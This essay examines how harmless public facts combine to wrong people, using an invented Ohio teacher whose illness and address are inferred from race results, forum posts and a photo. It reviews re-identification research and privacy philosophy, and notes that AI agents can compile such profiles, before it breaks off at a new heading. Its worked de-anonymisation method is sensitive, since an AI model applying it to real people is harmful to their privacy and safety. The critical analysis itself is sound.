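# When Harmless Observations Add Up to a Harm: Aggregation in AI Training and AI Profiling

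## How harmless facts add up

Aggregation means combining separate pieces of information, or separate acts, so that they work as a whole. Most of it is welcome, as when epidemiologists pool case reports or historians reconstruct families from parish registers. It raises moral and legal problems when the pieces concern living people who never expected anyone to combine them. Looking at one public post, photographing one licence plate or copying one web page usually wrongs nobody. Philosophers and judges disagree about how to judge someone who performs thousands of such acts and uses the results together. AI has made such acts very easy to perform.

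Carol Hendry, an invented example, is 47, teaches chemistry and lives in a mid-sized town in Ohio. The local running club posts its spring 10K results, which list her name, her age and her time of 58:12, up from 49:05 the year before. A "Carol H." complains in a review that the pharmacy on Mill Street ran out of her monthly injections the week before Easter. On a forum for people with multiple sclerosis, a user called "slowsplits" writes that they lost nine minutes over 10K since last spring, missed a dose before Easter because the pharmacy had none, and woke after the June storm to find a sycamore lying across the fence directly opposite. A neighbour's photo of Alder Street on the town's community page shows only a fallen sycamore, a crushed fence and a house with the number 15 on its door.

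Each of these is harmless by itself. The race result shows that a teacher has slowed down, the forum posts are about a stranger, and the photo shows a tree. Together, they show that Carol Hendry has multiple sclerosis and very probably lives at 14 Alder Street.

The claim is that combining many acts can wrong somebody even if none of the acts does so alone. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is a breach of what someone is owed, and either can occur without the other. The runner who beat Hendry to the age-group medal harmed her in this sense but did not wrong her. A stranger who assembles the file on her illness, reads it and burns it may never harm her, yet many people would think he has wronged her. Studies of data can measure how much a stranger could find out, and so how exposed Hendry is to harm, but they cannot settle whether finding it out would wrong her.

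### Three ways for parts to make a whole

In an additive whole, each part contributes a little and the total is roughly the sum. Each Saturday that a neighbour sees Hendry's car outside the pharmacy makes it slightly more likely that she takes regular medication. A critic of the watching can at least point to the little that each sighting reveals.

In a threshold whole, no harm occurs until the total passes a limit. A rising river, for example, floods a town only once it tops the levee. The last centimetre of water is no different from the first, so blaming the last centimetre for the flood seems arbitrary, but blaming the first seems even harder to justify.

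In a complementary whole, the parts together reveal something that no part reveals even slightly on its own. "Even slightly" can be exactly true. Suppose two hospital departments share a corridor and divide the week's four sessions as follows, with the same number of patients in each session.

| Day | Time | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Morning | Neurology |
| Tuesday | Afternoon | Eye clinic |
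| Thursday | Morning | Eye clinic |
| Thursday | Afternoon | Neurology |

Someone who learns only that Hendry goes on Tuesdays learns nothing about which department she attends, because the odds are still even. Learning only that she goes in the morning doesn't help either. But someone who learns both facts knows that she is a neurology patient. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The day and the time each carry zero bits about the department on their own, but together they carry one bit, which is enough to identify it.

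Any rule that judges disclosures one at a time would find no harm in either of these, even though together they reveal the secret. Blaming the second disclosure would not help, because the order is accidental. If each disclosure contributed a small part of the harm, a regulator could in principle impose a small penalty for each, but here neither disclosure does any harm by itself.

Something similar has happened with official statistics. The US Census Bureau publishes counts of people by small area, sex, age, race and other characteristics, and each table on its own appears to identify nobody. But the underlying records must match every count, and with enough counts very few sets of records remain possible. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) reports that individual records could be rebuilt from the published tables taken together. The people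 most at risk were those who were the only person of their sex and age group in their census block and who differed from their neighbours in race or ethnicity. The Bureau had tried to protect such people by swapping the records of selected households, but this did not account for what the tables would reveal in combination. Failures of this kind are one reason statisticians now use privacy budgets, which cap how much a whole series of releases may reveal.

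Hendry's case involves both complementary and additive facts. The forum posts and the race list are complementary because the posts describe an illness without naming the person, and the list supplies a name. The pharmacy review is additive. Several local runners may have lost nine minutes in a year, but the missed dose makes it much more likely that this runner is "slowsplits".

### The arithmetic of singling someone out

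Singling out one US resident takes a little over 28 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a question that splits a crowd evenly in two. Twenty-eight such halvings reduce a crowd of 268 million (2²⁸) to one person, and 29 do the same for 537 million. The US population lies between those two numbers. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the popular figures as 28.2 bits for the United States and 33 for everyone on Earth, though they quote this rule of thumb mainly to criticise it.

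People give their sex, birth date and postal area on all sorts of forms. Sex, treated as having two values, supplies 1 bit. A birth date within a hundred-year span has 36,500 possible values, which adds 15.2 bits. The 2000 census divided the United States into 33,233 postal areas, which adds another 15.0. The total is about 31 bits, or some 2.4 billion combinations. The country had 281 million people in 2000, so there were more than eight combinations per person.

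Three spare bits don't guarantee that everyone is unique. Even if every combination is equally likely and people fall into them at random, some people will share one by chance. If a combination has probability p and the population is n, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) uses this formula for a single record. With p at one in 2.4 billion and n at 281 million, the chance is about 89%, so roughly one person in nine would share a combination with someone else.

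A fact yields the most bits on average when all its values are equally common, and the bits of two facts add in full only if neither helps to predict the other. Real populations don't meet either condition. Postal areas differ enormously in number of residents, and age is correlated with place because students live in college towns and retired people in retirement communities. Cook calculates 29.7 bits for the same three facts in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, and acknowledges assuming independence more than once.

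Unevenness also means that the average describes few people well, because a rare value narrows down who someone is far more than a common one. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) noted that the 1990 census reported only two black women in Hampshire, Illinois, so race, sex and postal code alone came close to identifying either of them. By contrast, *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) calculated that a 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton, a marine base in California, shared his sex, age and postal code with 4,099 others. Even adding his exact birthday would leave about eleven candidates.

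The best-known estimate in this field comes from Sweeney's paper. Using 1990 census data, she estimated that postal code, sex and full birth date probably made 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million out of 248 million. For each postal code and age band, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The band from 19 to 24, for example, has 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a postal code had no more than 4,380 residents of those ages, she counted all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise, she counted none.

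The rule errs in both directions. If 4,380 people are assigned at random to 4,380 pigeonholes, only about 37% of them will be alone, because birthdays coincide. The postal code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so her rule counted none of them as unique. With 286 fewer residents, it would have counted all of them as unique, though about a third would actually be unique in either case.

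Golle redid the calculation with the 2000 census, which gave the number of men and women of each single year of age in each postal area. He assumed that births fall evenly over the year. In a group of n people who share a sex, a birth year and a postal code, the expected share whose birthday nobody else in the group has is then (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 76% in a group of 100, 58% in a group of 200, and almost nobody among the marines. Across the country, this makes 63% of the population unique. The same method gave 61% for 1990, against Sweeney's 87%. Golle wrote that he could not explain the gap because he lacked details of her methods, and guessed that coarser age data for 1990 might account for part of it. Sweeney also ignored shared birthdays, which probably accounts for another part. Both estimates are now old, but Golle's is the better one, and it still means that most Americans in 2000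 were unique by sex, date of birth and postal code, which they would have given to a shop.

Golle's paper also shows how suddenly people become unique. Postal code, sex and year of birth singled out 0.2% of the population. Adding the month of birth raised this to 4.2%, and adding the day raised it to 63.3%. The month supplies about 3.6 bits of information and the day about 4.9, so information accumulated fairly steadily while uniqueness jumped at the end. Anyone who had tested the fields one by one and stopped after the month would have concluded that the form was pretty safe. Information adds up, at least when the facts are independent, but the share of people who are unique can stay low until enough information has accumulated and then rise sharply.

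### Places, crowds and names

A few facts are enough to single someone out in location data, too. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records located each person to the hour and the nearest antenna, which is much less precise than GPS. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. To narrow 1.5 million people down to one, each of the four points only has to shrink the crowd by a factor of about 35, and few people are near a given antenna in a given hour. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that formula, making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

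Critics replied that such results come from small datasets and would fade in a whole country. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymisation, estimated that four points would single out as few as 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on records of a million people. From a sample of 200,000, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method underestimates the share because it treats every record as either unique or identical to exactly one other, which gives the lowest possible estimate. Their own model estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. On weaker assumptions, they could prove only a lower bound of 22%, rising to 87% with a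 fifth point. The estimate for four points therefore depends heavily on the model, though even 22% of 60 million is about 13 million people. People's habits also affect the share. In phone data from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that further points raised the share to no more than about 80%.

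The critics were right that the size of the crowd matters, and for some clues it matters a great deal. In a 2025 paper, Rocher and his co-authors worked out how a technique's success rate declines as the number of candidates grows. A technique that finds the right person 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000 should succeed only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Success at recognising authors by their style declined in this way in their data, which predate the experiments with language models. Face recognition declined far less. They forecast that one photograph would pick out the right person 62% of the time among all 7.5 billion people alive. The number of bits alone does not predict these success rates. At 40 bits, the success rate against the world's population could be 99% or 45%, depending on how unevenly the values are distributed.

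Aggregation can make people easier to identify by shrinking the crowd they are hidden in. A clue too weak to identify someone in a whole country may be enough in a town, and other facts can reveal the town. Nobody could pick out "slowsplits" from all Americans by prose style, but somebody might be able to pick her out from the forty women in their forties who ran one 10K in Ohio.

Re-identifying someone means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person. Even when the record is unique, this requires a second source that includes the name. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. She matched it against hospital data from which the names had been removed, and found the medical record of William Weld, then governor of the state. In 2019, Rocher and colleagues estimated that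 her match had a 77% chance of being correct, since another man in the area could have had the same details. If the record had included a fourth fact, that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%, even though the number of someone's children hardly identifies anybody on its own.

Many people whose details are unique stay unnamed when the second source has gaps. In 2013 Sweeney's team tried the same thing on volunteers who had put their DNA data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their postal code, birth date and sex, and that the team could name 241 of these, or 42%. That is well below the share who would be unique by Golle's calculation, but probably still more than the volunteers expected.

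A study of search histories produced a much lower figure. Search histories have been a known privacy risk since 2006, when the internet company AOL released some 20 million queries under pseudonyms and journalists identified one user from her searches. EU law now requires Google to share anonymised search data with rivals. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people in a sample of this data. They picked 98,501 people who had attended events such as conferences, built a description of each from public sources, and looked for their searches. They succeeded with 0.094%, or about 93 people, and Google, which had supplied the data, confirmed the matches. The team, which included El Emam, judged the risk insignificant by a threshold it had set in advance.

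This is good evidence that careful treatment of data works, at least against one team and for people of that sort. But each confirmed match cost only about €105, which would deter nobody, according to the study. The measures also protect the people who type the queries, and do little for the people whose names others type in. If a colleague of Hendry's searched for her name next to the word "sclerosis", the measures would protect the colleague but do little for Hendry.

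### One collector or many contributors

The file on Hendry has several contributors and one compiler, and the two roles raise different questions. The running club, the neighbour and Hendry herself each published something for their own reasons, and none of them could see the whole file. It would be absurd to expect the neighbour to have thought of multiple sclerosis before photographing a tree. If Hendry has any complaint against the contributors, it is about the unplanned combined effect of what they published, and it is hard to say what each should have done differently.

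The compiler, by contrast, performed a series of acts, could watch the total grow, and could have stopped. "I only read public pages" accurately describes each step he took but omits the plan that connected them. He also worked out Hendry's address, which nobody had published. He got it by inference, which means deriving an undisclosed fact from disclosed ones, in this case a fallen tree and a house number.

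AI systems now do both kinds of combining on a large scale. Machine-learning models find patterns in data and generally get better with more of it. In web-scale training, developers train such a model on text or images from a large part of the public web, which they collect by scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites. One company copies pages written by millions of people, and most single pages change the finished model very little. In that respect the whole is largely additive, and the product is a general tool that was not built to learn about Carol Hendry in particular.

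An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search. If someone asks an agent to find out about Hendry, it produces a profile, a compiled record about one identified or identifiable person. What the profile reveals depends on how her traces complement one another. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) that AI mostly remixes familiar privacy problems and often makes them much worse. One of his examples is inference, which generates new data about people. This blurs the line between collecting data and processing them, and lets companies get around rules that treat the two separately.

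Agents also make it harder to say what counts as one act. Hendry's human compiler had to read the race list, notice the nine minutes and look for the tree. Someone who uses an agent types one sentence and gets back the person's illness and address. The agent may run dozens of searches to find them, and the user need not look at any of the pages it used.

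## The moral argument that the whole can be wrong when no part is

The stranger who compiled the file on Carol Hendry has an obvious defence: anyone was free to read the pages he read. That defence relies heavily on the word "public", which, as Hartzog argues in *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), has no set definition in law or policy. But suppose he had every right to read each page. The argument that he may still have wronged her goes like this:

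1. Each observation, taken on its own, is permissible.
2. Together, the observations give the observer knowledge or power that none of them gives alone.
3. Hendry has a claim against his having that knowledge or power, or at least against his getting it in this way.
4. A series of acts can breach a claim even if no act in the series would breach it alone.
5. So the series can wrong Hendry even if no single observation does.

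A claim here is something that another person owes Hendry. The conclusion is only that such a series can be wrong, and many files are compiled without wronging anyone. The hospital timetable has already shown that two facts can together reveal something that neither reveals at all alone, so critics mostly dispute the other premises. Some deny that Hendry has any such claim. Others think that innocent steps can't lead to a wrong, whatever she is owed. Whether they can is partly a question of logic.

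### Two safe medicines

The heart drug nitroglycerin and sildenafil (Viagra) are each safe for many people, but taking both on the same day risks a fatal drop in blood pressure. A nurse may therefore give a suitable patient either drug, but not both.

In the standard form of deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, an act is permissible if at least one acceptable course of events includes it, and obligatory if every acceptable course of events does. The nurse has three acceptable days: one with neither drug, one with only nitroglycerin and one with only sildenafil. Giving each drug is permissible because an acceptable day includes it, but giving both is not, because no acceptable day includes both. Philosophers say that obligations, unlike permissions, agglomerate, meaning that someone who must do each of two things must do both. If every acceptable day includes feeding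 the patient and every acceptable day includes washing him, then every acceptable day includes both.

This point is a problem for the most direct defence of the compiler. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues for his Inference Principle, that whoever obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He compares the underlying idea to Robert Nozick's theory of property, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. In Mainz's version, whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable.

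"Unobjectionable step" can mean a step that would be fine by itself. The idea is false on this reading, because giving the patient his second pill would be fine by itself but may kill him after the first. The phrase can also mean a step that is fine given everything that has happened so far. The idea is much more plausible on this reading, but it no longer helps the compiler, because the dispute is about whether his last few searches were fine given what he already had.

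Mainz comes close to accepting this in a footnote. In his main example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys have failed. Smith didn't realise anyone could infer this and would rather Tom didn't know. Mainz thinks that Tom violates no right. But if Tom had asked for the information because he knew what he could infer from it, and knew that Smith didn't know and would mind, Mainz allows that Tom might have obtained it by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. Smith may say the same words in both cases, and only Tom's plan differs, so a step can look innocent until we know its purpose. The concession doesn't cover someone who only reads public pages, since reading deceives nobody.

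Logic alone can't take the argument further. Most pairs of permissible acts are also permissible together, like eating breakfast and reading the newspaper. The two drugs are an exception because the patient has an interest in staying alive and the nurse owes him some care. Whether the file is also an exception depends on what Hendry stands to lose and whether the stranger owes her some care too.

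### What Hendry might be owed

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 article "The Right to Privacy" is still the usual starting point for sceptics, thought that nobody has a right that others not know a fact. Rights can only limit how people acquire or use information. Thomson imagined having a shouting match with her husband with the windows open. She thought a passer-by who stops to listen behaves badly but violates no right of theirs. She also held that people can waive their rights over information by accident, for example by absent-mindedly leaving a private picture where a visitor would have trouble not seeing it. If she is right, Hendry has no claim against a stranger who reads what is in front of him and thinks about it.

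Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that people waive a right only on purpose. A driver who leaves the keys in the car has not given the car away. A decent neighbour who can't help hearing an argument through the wall doesn't try to make out the details. So people can keep a claim over a fact about themselves even when it becomes public by accident.

Rumbold and Wilson extend the right to privacy to inferences. In their example, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online under her own name to encourage people to donate theirs to research. She doesn't realise that a specialist could use it to detect a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher named Brian detects the disorder and tells the newspapers. On Thomson's view, Annabel waived her right to the DNA and to whatever can be inferred from it. Rumbold and Wilson say that Brian violates her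 right to privacy, because she did not intend to reveal the disorder when she published her DNA.

Hendry's case is in one respect stronger than Annabel's. Annabel's name was on the file, whereas Hendry wrote about her illness under the name "slowsplits", a clear sign that she didn't want her own name attached to it. This matters because Rumbold and Wilson's duty applies only to information that the observer has reason to think was once private and that the person would want to keep private. They think researchers may look for signs of flu in public tweets, since few people mind others knowing they have a cold. But they object to Samaritans Radar, a 2014 app from a suicide-prevention charity, which scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the author's followers without telling the author. The charity had said that "all the data used in the app is public". After a public outcry,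 it permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

Protest alone doesn't prove that anyone was wronged. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with profiles of about 120 million Americans. They cancelled it after some 30,000 letters of complaint, but still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, treats reactions like this as a sign of something that needs explaining, since they could reflect confusion or mere taste, and she looks for the explanation in two places.

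One explanation is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's term for information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. People tell doctors about their symptoms and banks about their debts, but they object if the bank learns their symptoms. This explains a good deal, but it fits awkwardly with the premise that no single step is wrong. If copying a race result into a medical file already breaks the running club's norms, then that step was wrong by itself, and the argument about wholes and parts is unnecessary.

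Her other explanation is about the act of combining observations. She describes a man whom four people see on 4 April 1997. One notices his blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him on a gay and lesbian rights march. No single sighting need bother him, but a stranger with a record of all four could learn a good deal about his life and make guesses about the rest.

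In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) classifies aggregation as a form of information processing, separate from collection, so a company that gathered every item properly could still create a problem by combining them. Part of the problem, he argues, is that aggregation upsets people's expectations about the limits on what others will find out about them. He also thinks it gives whoever holds the data power over the person, who may be judged on a picture that is both revealing and incomplete.

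Expectations of privacy are a weak basis for objecting to profiling because they shrink as profiling spreads. If every employer, landlord and first date compiled a profile, people would soon expect it, and on a pure expectation view they would then have no grounds for complaint. Nissenbaum saw the same danger for her contextual norms. She answered that at least some of these norms must protect something valuable in itself, such as people's ability to decide how close to let others come, though she admitted she had no full theory of them.

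Hendry's claim, then is better based on an interest. Rumbold and Wilson take one from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who grounds privacy in our interest in having reasonable control over how we present ourselves to different people. That control lets Hendry be a runner at the club, a patient on the forum and a teacher at school. Much depends on what counts as "reasonable", a word Rumbold and Wilson concede is vague, but people would still have this interest even if everyone came to expect profiling.

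It covers her diagnosis better than her address. She doesn't hide her address from her neighbours or the postman, and it isn't part of how she presents herself. The address is worrying because it lets a stranger find her. Her claim there is closer to a claim to safety, and is more about the power others have over her than what they know about her.

### Zero plus zero

Chief Judge David Sentelle made one of the neatest objections to this argument in *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010). Police in Washington had tracked Jones's car by GPS for about four weeks, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to rehear a ruling in Jones's favour. Sentelle dissented, reasoning that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in any one journey on a public road, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero."

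As arithmetic this is fine, but it assumes that privacy works by addition, and in the hospital timetable it didn't. Nissenbaum mentions a criminal case in which tax agents pieced together documents that the defendant had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide. Hardly any strip would be worth reading alone. (The court sided with the agents, on the ground that he had put the shreds in the rubbish and taken his chances.)

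Sentelle had a better point, though, which the shredded-paper comparison doesn't answer. He granted that the whole may reveal more than the parts do, but denied that this affected how much privacy Jones could expect. In his view, the expectation belongs to the person observed, so if Jones had none in any of his journeys, more diligent observation couldn't create one.

The reply is that Sentelle's sum leaves out a nonzero part, which is Hendry's expectation that strangers would not know she has multiple sclerosis. She had no expectation of privacy in her race time or in a fallen tree, but she had this one before the stranger opened the first page, so his diligence didn't create it.

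This works well for Hendry, because anyone can name the fact she was guarding, but less well for a month of car journeys. Jones presumably wanted to keep many things to himself, but it is harder to say which of them the tracking revealed and the separate journeys didn't. For this kind of surveillance, the argument has to appeal to a broader interest, such as an interest in nobody having a complete record of one's movements. That interest is real but vaguer, and Sentelle's doubts have more force against it.

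### Taking nothing

Mainz notes that one person can have information without depriving another of it. A stranger who works out Hendry's illness takes nothing from her, unlike a thief who steals her bicycle. Mainz also argues that merely having a thought can't violate a right. Someone's racist thoughts, for example, violate nobody's rights until they lead to discriminatory conduct.

His best example shows what the opposite view would require. Jones (a different Jones from the driver) loves talking about his pickup truck but keeps his politics to himself. His neighbour Tim, a data scientist, knows that most owners of that model vote Republican, and can't help inferring that Jones probably does too. If this inference violates Jones's right, Tim apparently ought to look away when the truck pulls into the drive and cover his ears when Jones talks about it. That is absurd, especially since Jones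 wants Tim to admire the truck.

Rumbold and Wilson had already considered a similar case, in which Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he works out her disorder from her anecdotes. They accept that he infringes her right if he makes any effort to do so, but they excuse conclusions that people can't avoid. For example, someone who tastes a friend's coq au vin can't help realising that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. Mainz replies that this excuse doesn't cover Tim, who knows in advance what he will conclude and could avoid finding out about the truck.

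Mainz is persuasive about Tim and, to a lesser extent, about Holmes. A right not to be the subject of other people's conclusions would be impossible to respect. But the stranger also searched, copied, compared and wrote things down, all of which he could easily have avoided. A duty not to compile a file on a woman he has never met would be a very small burden, and it wouldn't require anyone to block out what they hear.

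The fact that the compiler took nothing doesn't settle much either, because someone who reads Hendry's diary and puts it back has also taken nothing. Mainz would say that the diary reader got his information illegitimately and the compiler didn't. The philosopher Lauritz Munch disputes that contrast. According to Mainz, Munch sees no good reason, as far as privacy goes, to treat learning something with an X-ray device differently from learning the same thing by statistical inference. Mainz says that a full answer is beyond the scope of his paper, but suggests that people object to the X-ray and accept the statistics because the Inference Principle is true. That would explain the reactions, but it is a weak reply to someone who doesn't share them.

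However, Munch also weakens Rumbold and Wilson's argument that waiving a right must be deliberate. He points out that if consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes waive a right without meaning to, because their conduct can convey more than they intended. This has little effect on Hendry's case, since a pseudonym communicates the opposite of consent.

Some of what went into her file, such as the race results and the photo of the tree, came from other people. Mainz considers a similar case in which Facebook infers the politics of someone without an account from their friends' posts. He thinks this violates no right to privacy, because everybody draws conclusions about third parties from what their friends say. This is a fair point about ordinary conversation, but waiver seems irrelevant here, since a person can't waive a right through a photograph she didn't take. Whether she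 has a claim must depend on what the compiler does with other people's disclosures.

The stranger might also pick the wrong runner, and then his file would describe another woman as ill. Mainz sets mistaken inferences aside, saying he finds it strange to think that a false belief about someone could violate her privacy. He may be right, but a false file can still harm her, and an inference with more steps has more places to go wrong.

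### No single act to blame

The stranger can point to each page in turn and ask what was wrong with reading that one, and there is no good answer. Yet if the series was wrong, one might expect at least one of the readings to be wrong.

Philosophers know this problem best from Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, each of a thousand torturers flips a switch that puts one victim in agony. Later, each torturer instead turns a dial that raises the current for all thousand victims by an amount too small for anyone to feel. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of them could notice the difference any one torturer makes. Sanchez, a writer on privacy and technology, explains Parfit's point as being that the torturers act no less wrongly than before. Two writers in The New York Times (2018) applied the example to online shaming, where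 one rude comment may hardly matter but several hundred can crush a person.

Almost everyone agrees with Parfit about the torturers, but it has proved hard to say why he is right. His answer, which the New Statesman quotes, was that where we can't appeal to the effects of each act, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". The philosopher Jeff McMahan told the magazine that this solution is contentious. One doubt is whether a man who takes a single victim from no pain to agony really acts no worse than a man who makes an undetectable difference to each of a thousand. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted that people shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers but found all three of Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable, including the argument that pain can change by an amount too small to notice. Parfit himself changed his mind about the explanation in *What We Together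 Do*, a rough draft from 1988, writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". An argument about profiles would therefore be weaker if it depended on his original solution.

Fortunately it doesn't have to. The torturers are a hard case because there are a thousand of them. Imagine one torturer with one victim, turning one dial through a thousand notches. He tortured someone by turning the dial a thousand times, and we don't need to find a wrong notch to say so. Poisoners work in the same way, with doses that may each be too small to hurt. The compiler also carried out every step himself, in one afternoon, so the act to judge is the compiling of the file.

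He might object that this just gives the series a name. If he had stopped after the race results, he would have wronged nobody, so he must have crossed a line somewhere. Perhaps he did, or perhaps there is no exact point, just as there is no exact dose at which the poisoner's actions become an attempt on someone's life. A law may need an exact line even if morality doesn't, but that is a problem about applying a rule, and it doesn't show that he did nothing wrong.

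The running club, the neighbour and Hendry are more like the thousand torturers, but without the cruelty. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg called harm "accumulative" when it results from many contributions, each too small to do harm alone. In his main example, pollution, no single driver makes a city's air dangerous, and it would be unreasonable to charge one with poisoning it. Feinberg therefore left legislatures to decide how much pollution to tolerate and how to divide that amount among polluters. By analogy, a club might leave ages out of its published results without anyone having to accuse it of exposing Hendry's illness.

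The analogy is imperfect. Smog would roughly halve if every driver halved his emissions, but Hendry's file might be just as revealing if every contributor published half as much. Removing only the race results, on the other hand, might make it useless. Feinberg was also writing about harm, so his idea doesn't cover the stranger who reads the file and burns it.

### The biographer and the stalker

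Nissenbaum calls the objection that protecting people's privacy in public would put intolerable limits on everyone else the "knock-down" argument. If you walk through town in a red sweater, you can't require people to look away, forget what you wore or avoid mentioning it. Applied to aggregation, the objection is that any rule strict enough to restrict the stranger would also restrict biographers, reporters and neighbours with good memories.

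Nissenbaum replies that people consent to less than the argument requires. Someone buying a pregnancy test accepts that other shoppers may see it in the basket, but has not agreed to let a company record the purchase, sell the record and build a model of her behaviour. Nissenbaum also distinguishes exposing something from giving up control over it. Patents and copyright already work this way, since an inventor can publish a design without letting everyone manufacture it.

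This deals with the neighbour fairly well. Nissenbaum borrows an example from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, in which everyone on a street writes down what they see from their windows and then they pool their notes into a detailed profile of every passer-by. Somebody who merely remembers a lot hasn't compiled such a profile. Rumbold and Wilson quote Jane Jacobs, the writer on cities, on Joe Cornacchia, who kept a delicatessen in New York and usually held a dozen or so of his customers' keys to give to their visitors. He must have known a great deal about who was staying with whom, but his customers trusted him because he considered it none of his business.

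The biographer is harder to excuse, because he spends years writing things down and putting them together. Suppose Hendry wins a seat in the state senate. A biographer and a stalker each compile a file on her from the same public pages, and the two files match word for word. Both contain her diagnosis, her address and her Saturday trips to the pharmacy. Most people would think the stalker has wronged her before he leaves the house, and the biographer probably hasn't.

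Possession can't explain this, since the two men possess the same thing. It may explain why the biographer isn't entirely blameless. Somebody could steal his file, so he owes Hendry some care in keeping it. Rumbold and Wilson distinguish between infringing a right and violating it. Infringing a right means acting against it, perhaps with good reason, as when a woman tells the family that her sister has lost her job so that they can help. Violating it means infringing it without sufficient justification. Both men may infringe Hendry's right, but only the stalker violates it.

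Differences in how the information is used matter once they occur, but the stalker seems to be in the wrong before he has used anything. These differences also don't always favour the biographer, who may tell a hundred thousand readers about Hendry's illness while the stalker tells nobody. Thomson would probably still side with the biographer. According to Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, she thought that any right against publication would come from a right not to be caused distress, and that the public interest in a free press outweighs that right. Passing information on isn't always worse than finding it out. Rumbold and Wilson mention people who would hate a particular loved one to learn that they were adopted, but wouldn't care if anyone else knew.

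Power comes closer to explaining the difference between the stalker and the biographer. A stalker who knows Hendry's address and routine can find her alone, which is frightening even if he never does. The biographer could do it too, but other people can check him. He works under his own name, his publisher worries about lawsuits, and he will probably ask her for an interview. Hendry may not know that the stalker exists, and Nissenbaum observes that people who don't know what others know about them are easier to target and manipulate. If the biographer worked in secret and answered to nobody, his file would look much more like the stalker's.

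Most of what remains is a matter of purpose, though some philosophers would disagree. T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), argues that a person's intentions usually bear on what to think of him, and much less on whether his act was permissible. For example, a man who buys a kitchen knife intending to commit murder shows something terrible about himself, but one could say that buying the knife was still permissible.

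Compiling a file differs from buying a knife because the stalker's purpose determines which page he opens next, what he keeps and when he stops. A man who wants to catch Hendry alone goes on searching until he knows where she will be. Without some such purpose, his reading would be unconnected and there would be no series to judge.

It also makes the example of the matching files slightly unrealistic. A biographer has good reason to record a senator's illness if it affects her work, but hardly any to record when she collects her prescriptions. If the biographer's file matches the stalker's, he has collected details that he can't justify collecting for his book, and Hendry could fairly ask him why.

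### Which version survives

The argument fails in its broadest version, that any large enough collection of public facts about a person wrongs her. It would mean that every biographer wrongs their subject, and it would make size the test even though Hendry's whole file would fit on a postcard. A much narrower version, that the wrong consists only in using the file to threaten or hurt her, is true but hardly needs an argument, since the file is then just a tool, like a burglar's ladder.

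An intermediate view holds up better. If someone deliberately combines information about an identifiable person, and has reason to think the result will expose something she is guarding or give him power over her, he infringes a claim of hers, even if he was free to access every piece. He then needs a justification that covers what he collected. The reporter investigating a senator's finances will often have one, but the stalker can't. The running club doesn't need one, because it combined nothing and had no reason to foresee the result.

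Mainz could accept much of this, because he denies only that Facebook violates people's privacy by guessing their politics. He allows that it may act wrongly in how it uses those guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson thought that other rights, such as those over property and one's own body, could explain everything that people try to protect as private. It makes little practical difference which right the stalker has violated.

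If only use can be wrong, the stranger who reads Hendry's file and burns it has not wronged her. But if she is owed some control over who knows about her illness, he has wronged her, though she may never find out. The argument is weakest here, because she has lost only that control and is in no danger from him. Still, he could see that she had used a pseudonym, and he spent an afternoon getting round it out of curiosity.

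## Legal wrongs already built from a series of acts

The man who compiled Hendry's file could say that each step he took was lawful. In several areas of law that would not be a defence, because legislatures and courts have long punished or restricted series of acts that they would allow individually. The rules differ in which acts they cover, what makes those acts a single wrong, and who decides that they belong together. Most of the rules protect people from something more tangible than others knowing about them.

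### Two evenings on Alder Street

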